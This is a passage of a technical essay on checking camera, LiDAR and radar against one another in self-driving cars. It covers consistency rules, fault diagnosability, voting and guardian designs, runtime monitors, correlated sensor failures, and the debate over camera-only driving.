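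Their formula does not quite match the English rule. It applies only when two cars are visible with points in their boxes and one of them disappears behind the other in the next frame. The hidden car's box must then stay empty until the car is visible again. If the box of a car in full view is suddenly empty, that breaks the English rule but not the formula, which does not apply to that case.

The rule also needs a sensible N_min. Let α be the vertical angle between neighbouring laser beams and β the horizontal angle between neighbouring pulses, both in radians. A surface of height h and width w at distance d then receives about

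N(d) = hw/(αβd²)

points. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of them, because the pulses spread out in both directions. For the nuScenes LiDAR, 32 beams across 40 degrees give α ≈ 0.0225, and 35,000 points per scan give β ≈ 0.0057. The table applies this to a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide.

| Distance | Expected points | One fifth, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 66 | 14 |
| 20 m | 16 | 4 |
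| 30 m | 7 | 2 |
| 50 m | 3 | 1 |

No fixed minimum number of LiDAR points works across this range of distances. A minimum of ten would reject most pedestrians beyond about 26 metres, while a minimum of one would accept a box at 10 metres that contains a single stray point instead of the expected 66. Requiring a fixed share of the expected number, such as a fifth, avoids both problems and allows for dark clothes or a partly hidden body. Software also has to remove the points that come from the road, because otherwise the ground under a falsely detected pedestrian would count as evidence that someone is there.

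Even so, a real object's box can contain no LiDAR points, like that of the car in nuScenes that the camera recorded before the LiDAR had recorded any points on it. A mistaken detection's box can also contain many points. In a test described in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a camera network classified a poster as a truck, while the LiDAR network did not assign it to any vehicle class. A poster reflects laser pulses, so a rule that only counts points, without checking what kind of object reflected them, might well have accepted the truck.

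### Estimates and their claimed errors

Whether a difference of 1.5 metres between two distance estimates counts as disagreement depends on how accurate they claim to be. Tracking software commonly uses the normalised innovation test to decide. The innovation is the difference between a new measurement z and the value ẑ that the tracker predicted for it. If S is the variance expected for that difference, the two are consistent at the 95% level when

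(z − ẑ)²/S ≤ 3.84.

For a position in two dimensions, S is a matrix, the left-hand side becomes (z − ẑ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − ẑ) and the limit is 5.99.

Suppose a camera track puts a pedestrian at 20 metres and the LiDAR measures 18.5 metres with a standard error of 0.1 metres. If the camera track's reported standard error is 1 metre, the test gives 1.5²/(1² + 0.1²) = 2.2, so the two agree. If it is 0.5 metres, the result is 8.7 and they disagree. Software can therefore appear consistent by overstating its uncertainty. With a reported standard error of 5 metres, the track would pass even if the two distances differed by 9 metres.

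The test also flags 5% of comparisons when everything works as described. At 20 scans per second, that is about one false alarm per second for each person in view. A usable monitor needs a higher limit or has to raise an alarm only when the disagreement persists.

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, used intervals instead of probabilities. Each sensor i reports a value xᵢ and a maximum error eᵢ, and promises that the truth lies between xᵢ − eᵢ and xᵢ + eᵢ. All the intervals overlap if

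the largest xᵢ − eᵢ ≤ the smallest xᵢ + eᵢ.

If the camera and LiDAR intervals for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one sensor is faulty, meaning that its interval doesn't contain the true value. When up to f of n sensors may be faulty, the true value must lie between the smallest and largest values that at least n − f intervals contain.

Camera and LiDAR agree on a pedestrian's distance when their intervals overlap. If the camera gives 17 to 23 metres and the LiDAR gives 18.4 to 18.6, the pedestrian is between 18.4 and 18.6 metres away, provided both are right. If the LiDAR gives 25.9 to 26.1 instead, at least one sensor is wrong. With only two sensors, the combined interval then has to cover both readings, from 17 to 26.1 metres, and the cautious choice is to brake as if the pedestrian were 17 metres away. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*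 (2026) also notes, for cameras and radar, that disagreement alone does not identify the faulty sensor. Overlap is weak evidence that the sensors are right when the intervals are very wide, because such intervals nearly always overlap.

Some systems respond to a disagreement gradually. *RACF* (2026), a framework for correcting a car's distance readings, computes the gap between the camera's distance estimate and the LiDAR's. It keeps the camera's value if the gap is below a lower threshold, uses a repaired value if the gap is above an upper threshold, and mixes the two in between. Before computing the gap, it fits the LiDAR readings to the camera's scale using either high-confidence camera estimates or a clean calibration run. If those camera estimates were confidently wrong, the fit would hide part of the error that the comparison should reveal.

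### Measurements from different moments

All of these comparisons assume that both sensors measured the scene at the same time. A LiDAR that rotates ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, during which a cyclist at 5 m/s moves half a metre. Two correct measurements can therefore disagree. A fair tolerance grows with the time between them:

allowed difference = δ₀ + v_max × |t_camera − t_LiDAR|.

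Here δ₀ covers measurement error and v_max is the highest speed expected of the object. With a 50-millisecond gap, a cyclist moving at 5 m/s needs an extra 25 centimetres of tolerance. The car's own movement is easier to handle, because software can shift the older points to account for the known distance the car has travelled.

In *AsyncBEV*, Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one sensor falls behind. They gave CMT, a detector that combines images and LiDAR data, older nuScenes scans in place of current ones. They then measured its mAP with two corrections, one for the car's own movement and one, AsyncBEV, that also estimates how other objects have moved.

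| | No delay | 0.25 s delay | 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects, no correction | 70.3 | 35.9 | 24.8 |
| Stationary objects, own movement corrected | 61.0 | 59.8 | 58.6 |
| Moving objects, no correction | 36.8 | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| Moving objects, own movement corrected | 36.8 | 21.1 | 11.9 |
| Moving objects, AsyncBEV | 36.8 | 35.4 | 32.3 |

Correcting for the car's movement restores detection of almost all stationary objects but helps little with moving ones, such as crossing pedestrians. AsyncBEV predicts a velocity for each cell of a map of the ground and multiplies it by the delay between the sensors. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but only if the software knows the delay, so the method would fail if a time stamp were wrong.

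Wang and colleagues call a half-second delay a worst case that may be uncommon. They had to create the delays artificially because the publishers of nuScenes had discarded badly synchronised scenes. But even a 50-millisecond delay substantially reduced the detector's scores. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports larger effects when an attacker causes the delay. Delaying LiDAR by one frame cut a detector's mAP by up to 88.5%.

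Agreement also depends on when within a scan the LiDAR measured each object. *CATS-V2V* (2025), which describes a dataset recorded by several vehicles, gives each object its own time, the average time stamp of its laser points. The software then pairs the object with the camera frame nearest in time and moves the points to where they would have been when that frame was taken. Compared with matching whole scans by their time stamps, this raised the average IoU from 0.37 to 0.46 and the share of objects with an IoU of at least 0.5 from 39% to 59%. An object-matching rule with θ = 0.5 would still have rejected 41% of the objects, so a strict overlap threshold can produce many false disagreements even after careful alignment.

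### Agreement over half a second

Two measurements can agree by chance in a single frame. Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, therefore require agreement over a period of time. They are wary of Kalman filters and similar methods, which combine measurements using assumed error distributions. These assumptions are hard to get right in complex surroundings and may stop being true when a sensor fails.

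They tested their method in a simulated factory where people work near robots. One system locates each worker from a radio tag and another from camera images. At time t, the two systems are consistent about a worker if

|p_radio(t′) − p_camera(t′)| ≤ 0.05 metres for every t′ from t − 0.5 seconds to t.

One larger difference makes the whole half-second inconsistent. The monitor repeats the check every 0.02 seconds.

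While the positions agree, the robots work normally. When they disagree, the controller takes the worker's last consistent position and assumes that she could have moved in any direction at top speed:

|p(t) − p(t_last)| ≤ v_max × (t − t_last).

If this circle reaches the virtual fence around a robot, the robot stops. At a top speed of 2 m/s, the circle has a radius of 3 metres after 1.5 seconds. A car could use the same idea by treating a pedestrian as being anywhere she might have reached since both sensors last agreed. The circle grows quickly, so the car would soon have to slow down.

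To test the 5-centimetre tolerance, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated 60-second calibration runs with five workers and five robots. They required the reported position to be within 0.8 metres of the true position whenever the two positions agreed. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method for deriving a guarantee about a new run from calibration runs, and concluded that a new run would meet this requirement with at least 95% probability.

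The paper uses the symbol δ for both the 0.05-metre tolerance and the 5% failure probability. The two are separate choices, so relaxing the tolerance to 0.1 metres would not change the failure probability to 10%. Since a position that camera and LiDAR agree on may still be 0.8 metres off, the circle should arguably start with a radius of 0.8 metres rather than zero.

The radio system also reports more often than the camera, every 20 milliseconds rather than every 200. The printed algorithm appears to compare each radio position with the latest camera position. A worker walking at 1.4 m/s moves 28 centimetres between images, more than five times the tolerance. Unless the software estimates positions between images, the sensors might agree mainly about people who are standing still. The paper does not report how often the sensors agreed. This matters because the rule applies only when they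 agree, so a run in which they never agree satisfies it automatically.

Comparing the sensors was also easier in this setting than on a road. Each tag identifies its wearer, so the software could always match a radio position to the right worker. Pedestrians do not wear tags, so a car has to match its camera and LiDAR detections before it can compare them. The simulator also drew the radio errors at random around the true position, whereas heavy rain can degrade a camera and a LiDAR at the same time.

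### Comparing lists inside a safety zone

In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that compares camera and LiDAR detections directly. They require that at least two sensors consistently detect every object in a zone around the car. The zone extends in the direction of travel, and the software computes it from quantities such as the car's speed, steering angle, size and braking.

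The monitor first removes all objects outside the zone from both lists. If both lists are then empty, they count as consistent. Otherwise, it compares the class, distance, width and height of each camera object with those of each LiDAR object. Two objects match if every difference is below a threshold that engineers set through a hazard analysis. Since the sensors run at different rates, the monitor allows time for a match to appear. If an object is still unmatched at the timeout, the monitor reports that the lists are inconsistent.

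The zone keeps distant disagreements from causing alarms, but it can cause false alarms at its edge. If the zone ends at 20 metres and the two sensors place the same person at 19.8 and 20.1 metres, the monitor deletes her from one list and then finds no match for the detection that remains in the other. Matching the lists before applying the zone would avoid this.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three static scenes. A wooden dummy that only the LiDAR camera detected caused no alarm outside the zone but triggered one inside it. A traffic light inside the zone, detected by both sensors, caused no alarm. These results show that the monitor follows its rules in simple cases, but they don't provide a false-alarm rate or show how it responds to moving people.

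The two lists were also less independent than their names suggest. Both came from the same kind of image detector, YOLO Nano, and both apparently took their distances from the same LiDAR camera. An error in those distances would have affected both lists equally, so the monitor would have found no difference. The test vehicle in *Connected Dependability Cage* improves on this by using a conventional roof-mounted LiDAR and separate networks for images and laser points. This separation allowed the monitor to flag the poster.

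### A complete requirement

These definitions can be combined into one requirement for pedestrians. Whenever either sensor detects a pedestrian in the braking zone, then within a time T the other sensor confirms her, or she is occluded from that sensor or outside its view, or the car slows. With s as the sensor that detected pedestrian p, s′ as the other sensor, Z as the braking zone and ◇ for "eventually", this is

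□ ∀p, s. (if detected(p, s) and p ∈ Z, then ◇(0 to T) (confirmed(p, s′) or occluded(p, s′) or outside(p, s′) or slow(p))).

The zone has to allow for the waiting time. The car in the first braking example needed 16 metres to stop from 10 m/s. With T = 0.2 seconds, enough for four LiDAR scans at 20 per second, it travels another 2 metres while waiting, so the zone must reach at least 18 metres ahead. The zone also has to be wide, because the car needs 2.8 seconds to wait, react and stop, and a person running at 3 m/s covers over 8 metres in that time. On a city street, the zone therefore includes much of the pavement.

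Whether LiDAR confirms a pedestrian detected by the camera should depend more on position than on class, because a car that slowed whenever the LiDAR software failed to recognise a pedestrian would slow constantly. It is more practical to accept any LiDAR object at nearly the same place. The position tolerance should grow with the time between the two measurements, and the minimum number of laser points should fall with distance. Each LiDAR object should confirm only one person.

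The exception for occlusion requires evidence that something nearer blocks the line from sensor s′ to the pedestrian, not just overlapping boxes in the image. The exception only removes the requirement that s′ confirm the detection. If the roof LiDAR detects a child behind a parked car that blocks the camera's view, the planner must still allow for the child stepping out.

A pedestrian is outside a sensor's view when she stands where it could not detect anyone, even in perfect conditions. Engineers can work out these areas in advance. A camera dazzled by the sun must still confirm a pedestrian, since otherwise it would be excused just when it is failing. A person lying close to the car may be below every LiDAR beam. For example, if a LiDAR is 1.8 metres above the road and its lowest beam points 30 degrees downwards, that beam reaches the road about 3 metres away. After the San Francisco crash,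 an exception for such areas would have excused the LiDAR from confirming the woman beside the taxi. Within a few metres of the car, one detection should be enough to keep it from moving.

The last option, slowing down, is the only one that the car controls, so it can meet the requirement even when the sensors continue to disagree. slow(p) should mean that the car is braking at some minimum rate or is already slow enough to stop before it reaches p. If it meant only the second, the car would often break the rule even while braking as hard as it could. With a person 10 metres ahead, the car in the example would have to slow from 10 to 7.4 m/s, which takes about half a second of full braking. But the formula requires braking at only one moment in each period T, so a car could satisfy it by braking briefly again and again. A stricter version would require continuous braking until one of the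 other conditions holds.

Braking moderately for an unconfirmed pedestrian is reasonable, because braking hard for a false detection is dangerous. But a car with weak detectors would brake too often, even if only moderately. The separate detectors that Luo and colleagues tested on KITTI produced correctly matched pairs for only 22% of pedestrians in single frames. Waiting for several frames would raise that share, but a car with such detectors would probably still slow down for many of the people it passed.

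The time T is only for deciding what to do about an unconfirmed detection. It should not delay braking for someone already in the car's path, such as when a child runs out between parked cars and every tenth of a second matters.

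## When the sensors disagree, and when both are wrong

When only one sensor detects a pedestrian, a car can slow down without knowing which sensor is right. That only works as a temporary response, because a car that braked at every disagreement would make little progress. To keep driving, it has to work out which sensor is wrong, and it cannot do that by comparing one camera with one LiDAR.

### Why two sensors are not enough

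If only the camera software detects a pedestrian, its output disagrees with the LiDAR software's, but the disagreement looks the same whether the camera software falsely detected a pedestrian or the LiDAR software missed a real one. Adding a radar allows two more comparisons, camera with radar and LiDAR with radar. If only one of the three is wrong, the pattern of failed comparisons then shows which one.

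| What is wrong | Camera and LiDAR | Camera and radar | LiDAR and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | disagree | disagree | agree |
| LiDAR only | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Radar only | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Camera and LiDAR, in the same way | agree | disagree | disagree |

The last two rows are identical. If the camera and the LiDAR both miss a pedestrian whom the radar detects, the radar appears to be the faulty sensor. Three sensors are therefore enough to identify a faulty one only if the other two are correct.

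Preparata, Metze and Chien (1967) studied the general problem for groups of computer processors that test one another, in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*. They assumed that a working unit always judges another unit correctly, while a faulty unit's verdict can be anything. To identify any t faulty units, a system of n units then needs

n ≥ 2t + 1.

2t units are too few because they could split into two groups of t, where every unit passes the members of its own group and fails the members of the other. The test results would then be the same whichever group was faulty.

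Having enough units is necessary but not sufficient. Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved that each unit must also be tested by at least t others, and that for every p from 0 to t − 1, every group of n − 2t + p units must test more than p units outside the group. The last condition rules out systems in which groups of units mostly test their own members.

The formula counts faulty sensors regardless of what caused the faults. A camera and two LiDARs of the same model satisfy n ≥ 3, but if one LiDAR misses a dark coat, the other probably will too, and together they would outvote the camera.

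### Earlier frames as witnesses

A car can check its perception in more ways without extra sensors by also comparing its present data with data from a moment ago. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) represents such comparisons in a temporal diagnostic graph. Each node is one run of a software module, such as the camera detector at a particular moment, and each edge is a consistency test between two nodes. Some tests compare different sensors at the same moment, and others compare consecutive outputs, since a pedestrian can move only so far in a fraction of a second. When tests fail, a program searches for a set of faulty nodes that explains the results.

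They applied this to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo's object detection produces one list of objects each from camera, LiDAR and radar, and a fourth that combines the three. The monitor can always identify one fault by testing these outputs at a single moment, and it can identify two if it also tests them against earlier outputs.

The improvement is smaller than it seems, because the camera counts as a separate node in each frame. A camera detector that is wrong in two frames already produces the two faults the guarantee allows. If the camera and LiDAR both miss a pedestrian they detected in the previous frame, that earlier frame can reveal the error. But if neither has detected the pedestrian since she came into view, two frames contain four faults, and the guarantee no longer applies.

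The fused list is also weak evidence because it depends on the other three. Antonante and colleagues showed the problem with such dependence in a second experiment, on locating the car, in which they fed it false GPS readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. The monitor always detected a fault. But the false readings also corrupted Apollo's estimate of the car's position, which made two faults in a graph that could identify only one. The monitor identified both faulty modules in 46% of cases when it used data from two consecutive moments, and never when it used data from one.

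### An overturned truck and a deer

The main test of the 2021 monitor recreated a crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned truck. In 20 of 40 simulated drives, a truck lay across Apollo's lane. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 14 of those 20 drives and crashed in all 14. On average, the monitor raised the alarm about four seconds before impact.

Depending on the weather and traffic, 92% to 100% of the serious alarms were correct, meaning that a collision followed within 20 seconds. The worst result was in rain, when Apollo wrongly detected patches of wet road as obstacles. Antonante and colleagues conclude that the monitor would have prevented nearly all the accidents. But the correct and false percentages add up to 100 in every condition, so they are probably shares of the alarms. If so, they don't show how many collisions happened without an alarm.

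A later paper, *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022), allows for unreliable tests. Its 18 tests for Apollo compare each pair of outputs for missing or invented objects, position errors of at least 2.5 metres and wrong classes. If the tests never err, the monitor can identify any five faults. The number falls to three if a test may pass when everything it checks is wrong, and to zero if a test may pass whenever anything it checks is wrong. The experiment with the non-probabilistic method assumes the last case, so its results come with no guarantee.

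The probabilistic method instead learns from examples how test results relate to faults. In the paper's simplest model, each fault has its own chance of making a test fail. Ignoring false alarms, a test that detects each fault with 90% probability would pass 10% of the time if one detector is wrong and 1% of the time if both are. Under this model, a second fault makes a pass less likely, but when both detectors miss the same pedestrian, the two lists agree and the test passes.

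The table shows how often each method was right about whether a possible fault was present, in simulated scenes that included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck.

| Method | One moment | Two consecutive moments |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Smallest set of faults that explains the results | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| Always blame the less trusted output | 92.4% | 90.2% |

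The last row uses a fixed ranking of the outputs, from most to least trusted: radar, the fused list, LiDAR and camera. It comes within one percentage point of the probabilistic method when both use a single moment. Adding earlier frames cannot reduce the number of faults that a perfect method could identify, but in practice it made two of the three methods worse. The percentages make every method look better than it is, because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. Antonante and colleagues report that, for a single moment, 85% of the faults the probabilistic method identified were real, and that it found 67% of the real ones.

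In another simulation, a deer crossed the road. At first the radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the deer got closer, it left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's. The camera and LiDAR detectors both missed it, so their lists agreed and the alarm stopped while the car was still heading for the deer. The alarm resumed when the radar detected the deer again.

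A car would have stopped in time if it had started braking at the first alarm and kept braking after the alarm ended. Antonante and colleagues suggest improving the test to account for the possibility that the deer is still there after it leaves the radar's view. The software should treat the danger as present until there is evidence that it has gone, as it should with a person beside the car.

Another way to settle a disagreement is to check both sensors against past frames, which *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* proposes as an optional tie-breaker. Software would take the fused scene from the last few frames, adjust for the car's own movement and predict what each sensor should now detect. The sensor whose reading was further from the prediction would be more likely to be at fault. The researchers did not build or test this tie-breaker.

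A tie-breaker that relies on the prediction has an obvious weakness with pedestrians. When a child steps out from between parked cars, the prediction is still an empty road, so the first sensor to detect her disagrees with it. The tie-breaker would then choose the sensor that missed her.

### Acting on one sensor or on both

Because a car often can't tell which sensor is wrong, engineers need a rule for acting anyway. Suppose the camera software misses 2% of pedestrians and the LiDAR software misses 3%, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either detects someone, it misses only the people whom both miss:

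0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, or 0.06%.

If it brakes only when both detect someone, it misses everyone whom at least one of them misses:

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494, or 4.9%.

False alarms change in the opposite direction. The next table assumes that the camera software reports a nonexistent pedestrian in 1% of frames and the LiDAR software in 2%. The last row adds a radar that misses 5% of pedestrians and reports a nonexistent one in 3% of frames.

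| The car brakes if | Missed pedestrians | Frames with a false alarm | Time between false alarms at 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| camera or LiDAR detects someone | 0.06% | 2.98% | 3 seconds |
| camera and LiDAR both do | 4.94% | 0.02% | 8 minutes |
| any two of the three sensors do | 0.30% | 0.11% | 1.5 minutes |

These are rates for single frames. Requiring a detection to last for several frames would reduce the false alarms, but it would also delay the response to real people.

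Needless braking is a hazard as well as a nuisance. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes at 7 m/s² for a pedestrian who does not exist. If a driver following 15 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the second car hits the first at about 10 m/s. That driver was following too closely, but many people do, and a car that often brakes needlessly will eventually do so in front of one of them.

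The braking rule can depend on where the car is driving. Braking on a single detection makes sense outside a school at 20 mph, where a needless stop does little harm. On a motorway, where pedestrians are rare and hard braking is dangerous, it is more reasonable to brake gently at first and brake hard only once the detection is confirmed.

Many cars use a neural network to combine sensor data, and the network doesn't explicitly follow any of these rules. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested five such camera-radar systems by disturbing one sensor at a time. Moderate disturbances to the camera images caused severe errors, while disturbing the radar usually did less damage. The researchers attribute this to the systems' heavy reliance on camera data and their tendency to filter out radar points that don't fit. A car with such a network may therefore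 fail whenever its camera does, even though it also has radar.

### Braking only for faults that matter

A car can also avoid needless braking by checking whether a disagreement affects its plans. If the sensors disagree about a pedestrian on the far pavement who is walking away, the car can usually drive on. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) points out that perception faults are so frequent that performing a safety manoeuvre for each one would badly impair driving. Its method compares the scene as the car perceives it with a plausible alternative, such as the same scene with an extra pedestrian whom only the radar detected.

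A prediction program generates many possible futures for both scenes and scores how dangerous each one is for the car's planned path. Let A be the score in the perceived scene, B the score in the alternative, and θ a limit that nearly all futures of the perceived scene stay below. The added risk is

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

the probability that the alternative is dangerous given that the perceived scene is not. The car acts if R is above 0.9 with 90% confidence.

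Antonante and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios with perception faults, 24 of which ended in a collision. At its best setting, the method raised an alarm in 22 of the 24 collision scenarios and in five of the other 76. The alarms before collisions came 4.7 seconds before impact on average. A more cautious method, which assumes that other road users might steer towards a collision, raised an alarm in 23 of the 24 collision scenarios but also in about 71 of the 76 harmless ones.

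The results are encouraging but depend on information that a real car would not have. In the experiment, the method received the correct fault diagnosis as input, and the alternative scene was built from ground truth with a little noise added. The approach also assumes that at least one module is right. If every sensor has missed the pedestrian, no alternative scene will include her.

The best setting also has a mathematical problem. It defines θ as the limit that 99% of the futures stay below. With 1,000 samples, the formula adds a margin of about 4 percentage points for sampling error, which raises the requirement above 100%. As printed, the formula could never trigger an alarm. The experiment must have handled this case differently, so the stated confidence may not apply here.

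### Voting and guardians

Two-out-of-three voting works well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is in the lane, but is harder to apply when there are many possible answers. If one system would steer left around an obstacle, another would steer right and a third would brake, there is no majority, and averaging the two steering commands would send the car straight into the obstacle.

Mobileye's answer is a design called primary-guardian-fallback. The primary system proposes what to do. The guardian only judges whether the proposal is acceptable. If it is, the car carries it out, and if not, the car uses the fallback system's proposal. No single failure produces an unacceptable action:

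| What fails | What happens |
|---|---|
| Primary | The guardian rejects the bad proposal, and the car uses the fallback's good one. |
| Guardian | It may reject a good proposal, but the fallback's proposal is also good. |
| Fallback | The guardian accepts the primary's good proposal, so the car never uses the fallback. |

If each part fails independently with probability p, the whole design fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, the same as in two-out-of-three voting. For p = 1%, that is 0.03%. The advantage is that the guardian only has to check a path, which is often much easier than finding a good one.

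The design protects against one failure at a time. If the primary system misses a pedestrian and plans a path through them, a guardian that relies on the same list of objects will accept the path. The guardian therefore needs its own information about the road.

### A lightweight monitor

A second full perception system can check the first, but it needs a lot of computing power. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving: A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues at Intel Labs, 2021) describes a much simpler check. It divides the 100 by 100 metres around the car into square cells and marks as occupied those that contain LiDAR points, ignoring points from the road surface. If the box around a detected object contains no occupied cells, the object may not exist. If occupied cells lie outside every box, the main system may have missed something or put it in the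 wrong place. A separate check tests whether each object's movement is physically plausible.

The grid uses LiDAR points directly, without a neural network, so unlike a comparison of two detectors, it is not affected by errors in training labels. It can register that something is in the road even if no detector has been trained to recognise it.

Buerkle and colleagues tested the grid on real LiDAR data from nuScenes. They used the human labels as the car's list of objects, moved the objects further away than they really were, and counted how many of these errors the monitor found. It found about 90% of the larger errors. Most of the misses happened because another object partly or fully hid the labelled one from the LiDAR. In simulation, the grid reliably found errors of 0.7 metres with 0.5-metre cells and 0.4 metres with 0.2-metre cells.

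The nuScenes test covered only position errors. The researchers left out the movement check because they had no true speeds to compare with, and left out missed and invented objects because they had studied those in earlier work. Starting from human labels also made the task cleaner than it would be on the road, where the list of objects would contain a real detector's mistakes.

In simulation, the movement check detected sudden speed errors above 2 m/s, but it reliably detected permanent ones only above 6 m/s. The target was 3 m/s, roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian. If the main system classes a running child as stationary and never corrects itself, its estimate of her speed is off by perhaps 4 m/s. The movement check might miss that error, and the grid check does not use speed.

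The two checks together took about 30 milliseconds on a small processor of a type that can meet car safety standards. False alarms were rare in a simulated street with pedestrians. Buerkle and colleagues treat falsely detected objects as a comfort problem rather than a safety problem, which underestimates the danger of braking hard in front of other traffic.

### Why sensors fail together

The main argument for several sensors is a multiplication. Suppose one subsystem drives by camera and another by radar and LiDAR, and each makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that both make one in the same hour is

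1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000,

or once in 100 million hours. That is attractive for testing as well as for safety. Engineers can measure a failure rate of once in 10,000 hours with a modest fleet, but not one of once in 100 million.

Nobody expects the mistakes to be perfectly independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a weaker assumption in their paper on RSS. They require only that, for some moderate number c,

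P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails).

The constant c limits how often two sensors fail together compared with independent sensors: no more often if c = 1, and at most five times as often if c = 5. If each of three systems fails with probability p, every pair meets this limit, and the car follows the majority, the chance of a wrong decision is at most 3cp².

The assumption that camera and LiDAR will rarely make the same mistake is plausible in light rain but less so in thick fog. The argument for it is that bad weather affects the two sensors differently. The camera may miss an object, while the LiDAR may report one that isn't there because its pulses bounce off drops in the air. In thick fog, however, few pulses return from a distant pedestrian, so the LiDAR can miss her for the same reason as the camera.

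Even a rare shared cause has a large effect. Suppose 1% of each subsystem's failures come from something that makes both fail at once. Shared failures then occur once in

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 hours,

which is about a hundred times as often as the multiplication suggested, so c is about 100. Making each subsystem ten times as reliable would not restore the advantage. If 1% of the remaining failures still had a shared cause, the joint rate would improve only tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

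I think this is a serious objection to the testing argument. After 10,000 hours of driving, engineers would probably have recorded no joint failures, whether the true rate was once in a million hours or once in 100 million. Telling these rates apart directly would take millions of hours of driving, which the multiplication was supposed to avoid.

Several shared causes are already familiar:

- **Occlusion.** A parked van hides a child from every sensor on the same side of it. Most of the objects that the Intel monitor could not check in nuScenes were hidden from the LiDAR, and a camera mounted nearby would often have had its view blocked as well.
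- **Weather.** Fog, spray and heavy snow weaken light whether it comes from the sun or from a laser.
- **Common labels.** If people label a dataset once and engineers use it to train both networks, both learn the same omissions. The nuScenes labels leave out people whom no LiDAR or radar point touched.
- **One calibration.** If software uses the same wrong camera angle to combine the data and to check the result, the error may not show up in either.

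Training data may also explain why both detectors failed on the deer. Apollo's camera detector was trained on Waymo's public dataset, which labels vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs but not animals. If the LiDAR detector's training data had the same gap, both networks failed for the same reason even though the sensors worked as intended. Researchers have also built objects that cause camera and LiDAR detection to fail at the same time.

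Sensors can even fail together when nothing affects both directly, simply because some people are harder to detect. Suppose 10% of pedestrians are partly hidden. The camera software misses 11% of these and 1% of the others, which makes 2% overall. The LiDAR software misses 21% and 1%, which makes 3% overall. Within each group, the errors are independent. The proportion of pedestrians whom both miss is

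0.1 × 0.11 × 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0024, or 0.24%.

That is four times the 0.06% calculated earlier from the same averages. Combining the sensors still helps a great deal, but less than you would expect from the averages.

Engineers can measure this dependence on labelled recordings by dividing the rate at which both detectors miss the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) shows how to include dependent errors when planning test drives. Published values for camera and LiDAR on real roads are much harder to find. A value measured from ordinary single-frame misses would also provide little information about the rare failures that last long enough to cause a crash.

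### Cameras alone or several sensors

Carmakers disagree about whether LiDAR and radar are worth having. Tesla's cars rely on cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in a post on X in August 2025 that LiDAR and radar make a car less safe because they can contradict the cameras, leaving it unclear which sensor the car should follow.

There is a good case for his view. People drive mainly by sight, and road signs, signals and lane markings are designed to be seen. Cameras record far more detail than LiDAR. They are also cheap enough to fit to millions of cars, and recordings from those cars can help train the software. An extra sensor also adds false alarms of its own. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, showed examples in which radar had lost track of a car that was braking hard, or had contributed to needless braking near a bridge. Buerkle and colleagues, who favour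 checking one sensor with another, concede that the weakest channel often determines how the whole system behaves.

But removing a sensor ends the disagreement without correcting the remaining sensor's errors. If the camera software misses a pedestrian, a car without LiDAR has no second reading to contradict it. A car with both sensors can also slow down before deciding which one is right. Musk's argument is stronger against a car that brakes hard at every conflict or combines its sensor data badly.

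Dropping radar did not end needless braking either. Tesla stopped fitting it to North American Model 3 and Model Y cars in May 2021. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2021 and 2022 cars of both models after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Musk also said Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because their sensors conflicted, but Waymo opened freeway rides to the public less than three months later.

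The comparison with human drivers shows that sight can be enough to drive as well as a person. It doesn't show that current software gets as much information from a camera image as a person gets from their eyes, or that sight is enough to drive much better than people do, especially at night.

Waymo takes the opposite approach. Its sixth-generation system, which began operating without a human driver in February 2026, has 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars. The company argues that overlapping sensors of different kinds make up for one another's weaknesses, for example in bad weather. Mobileye goes further by developing a camera subsystem and a radar-LiDAR subsystem that can each detect the surroundings alone and that share as little as possible.

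Some evidence supports using LiDAR as well as cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A second kind of sensor should help most in these conditions, although LiDAR also struggles in fog and dust. But four crashes without a comparison group can't show that LiDAR would have prevented any of them, and a human was supposed to be supervising the car each time.

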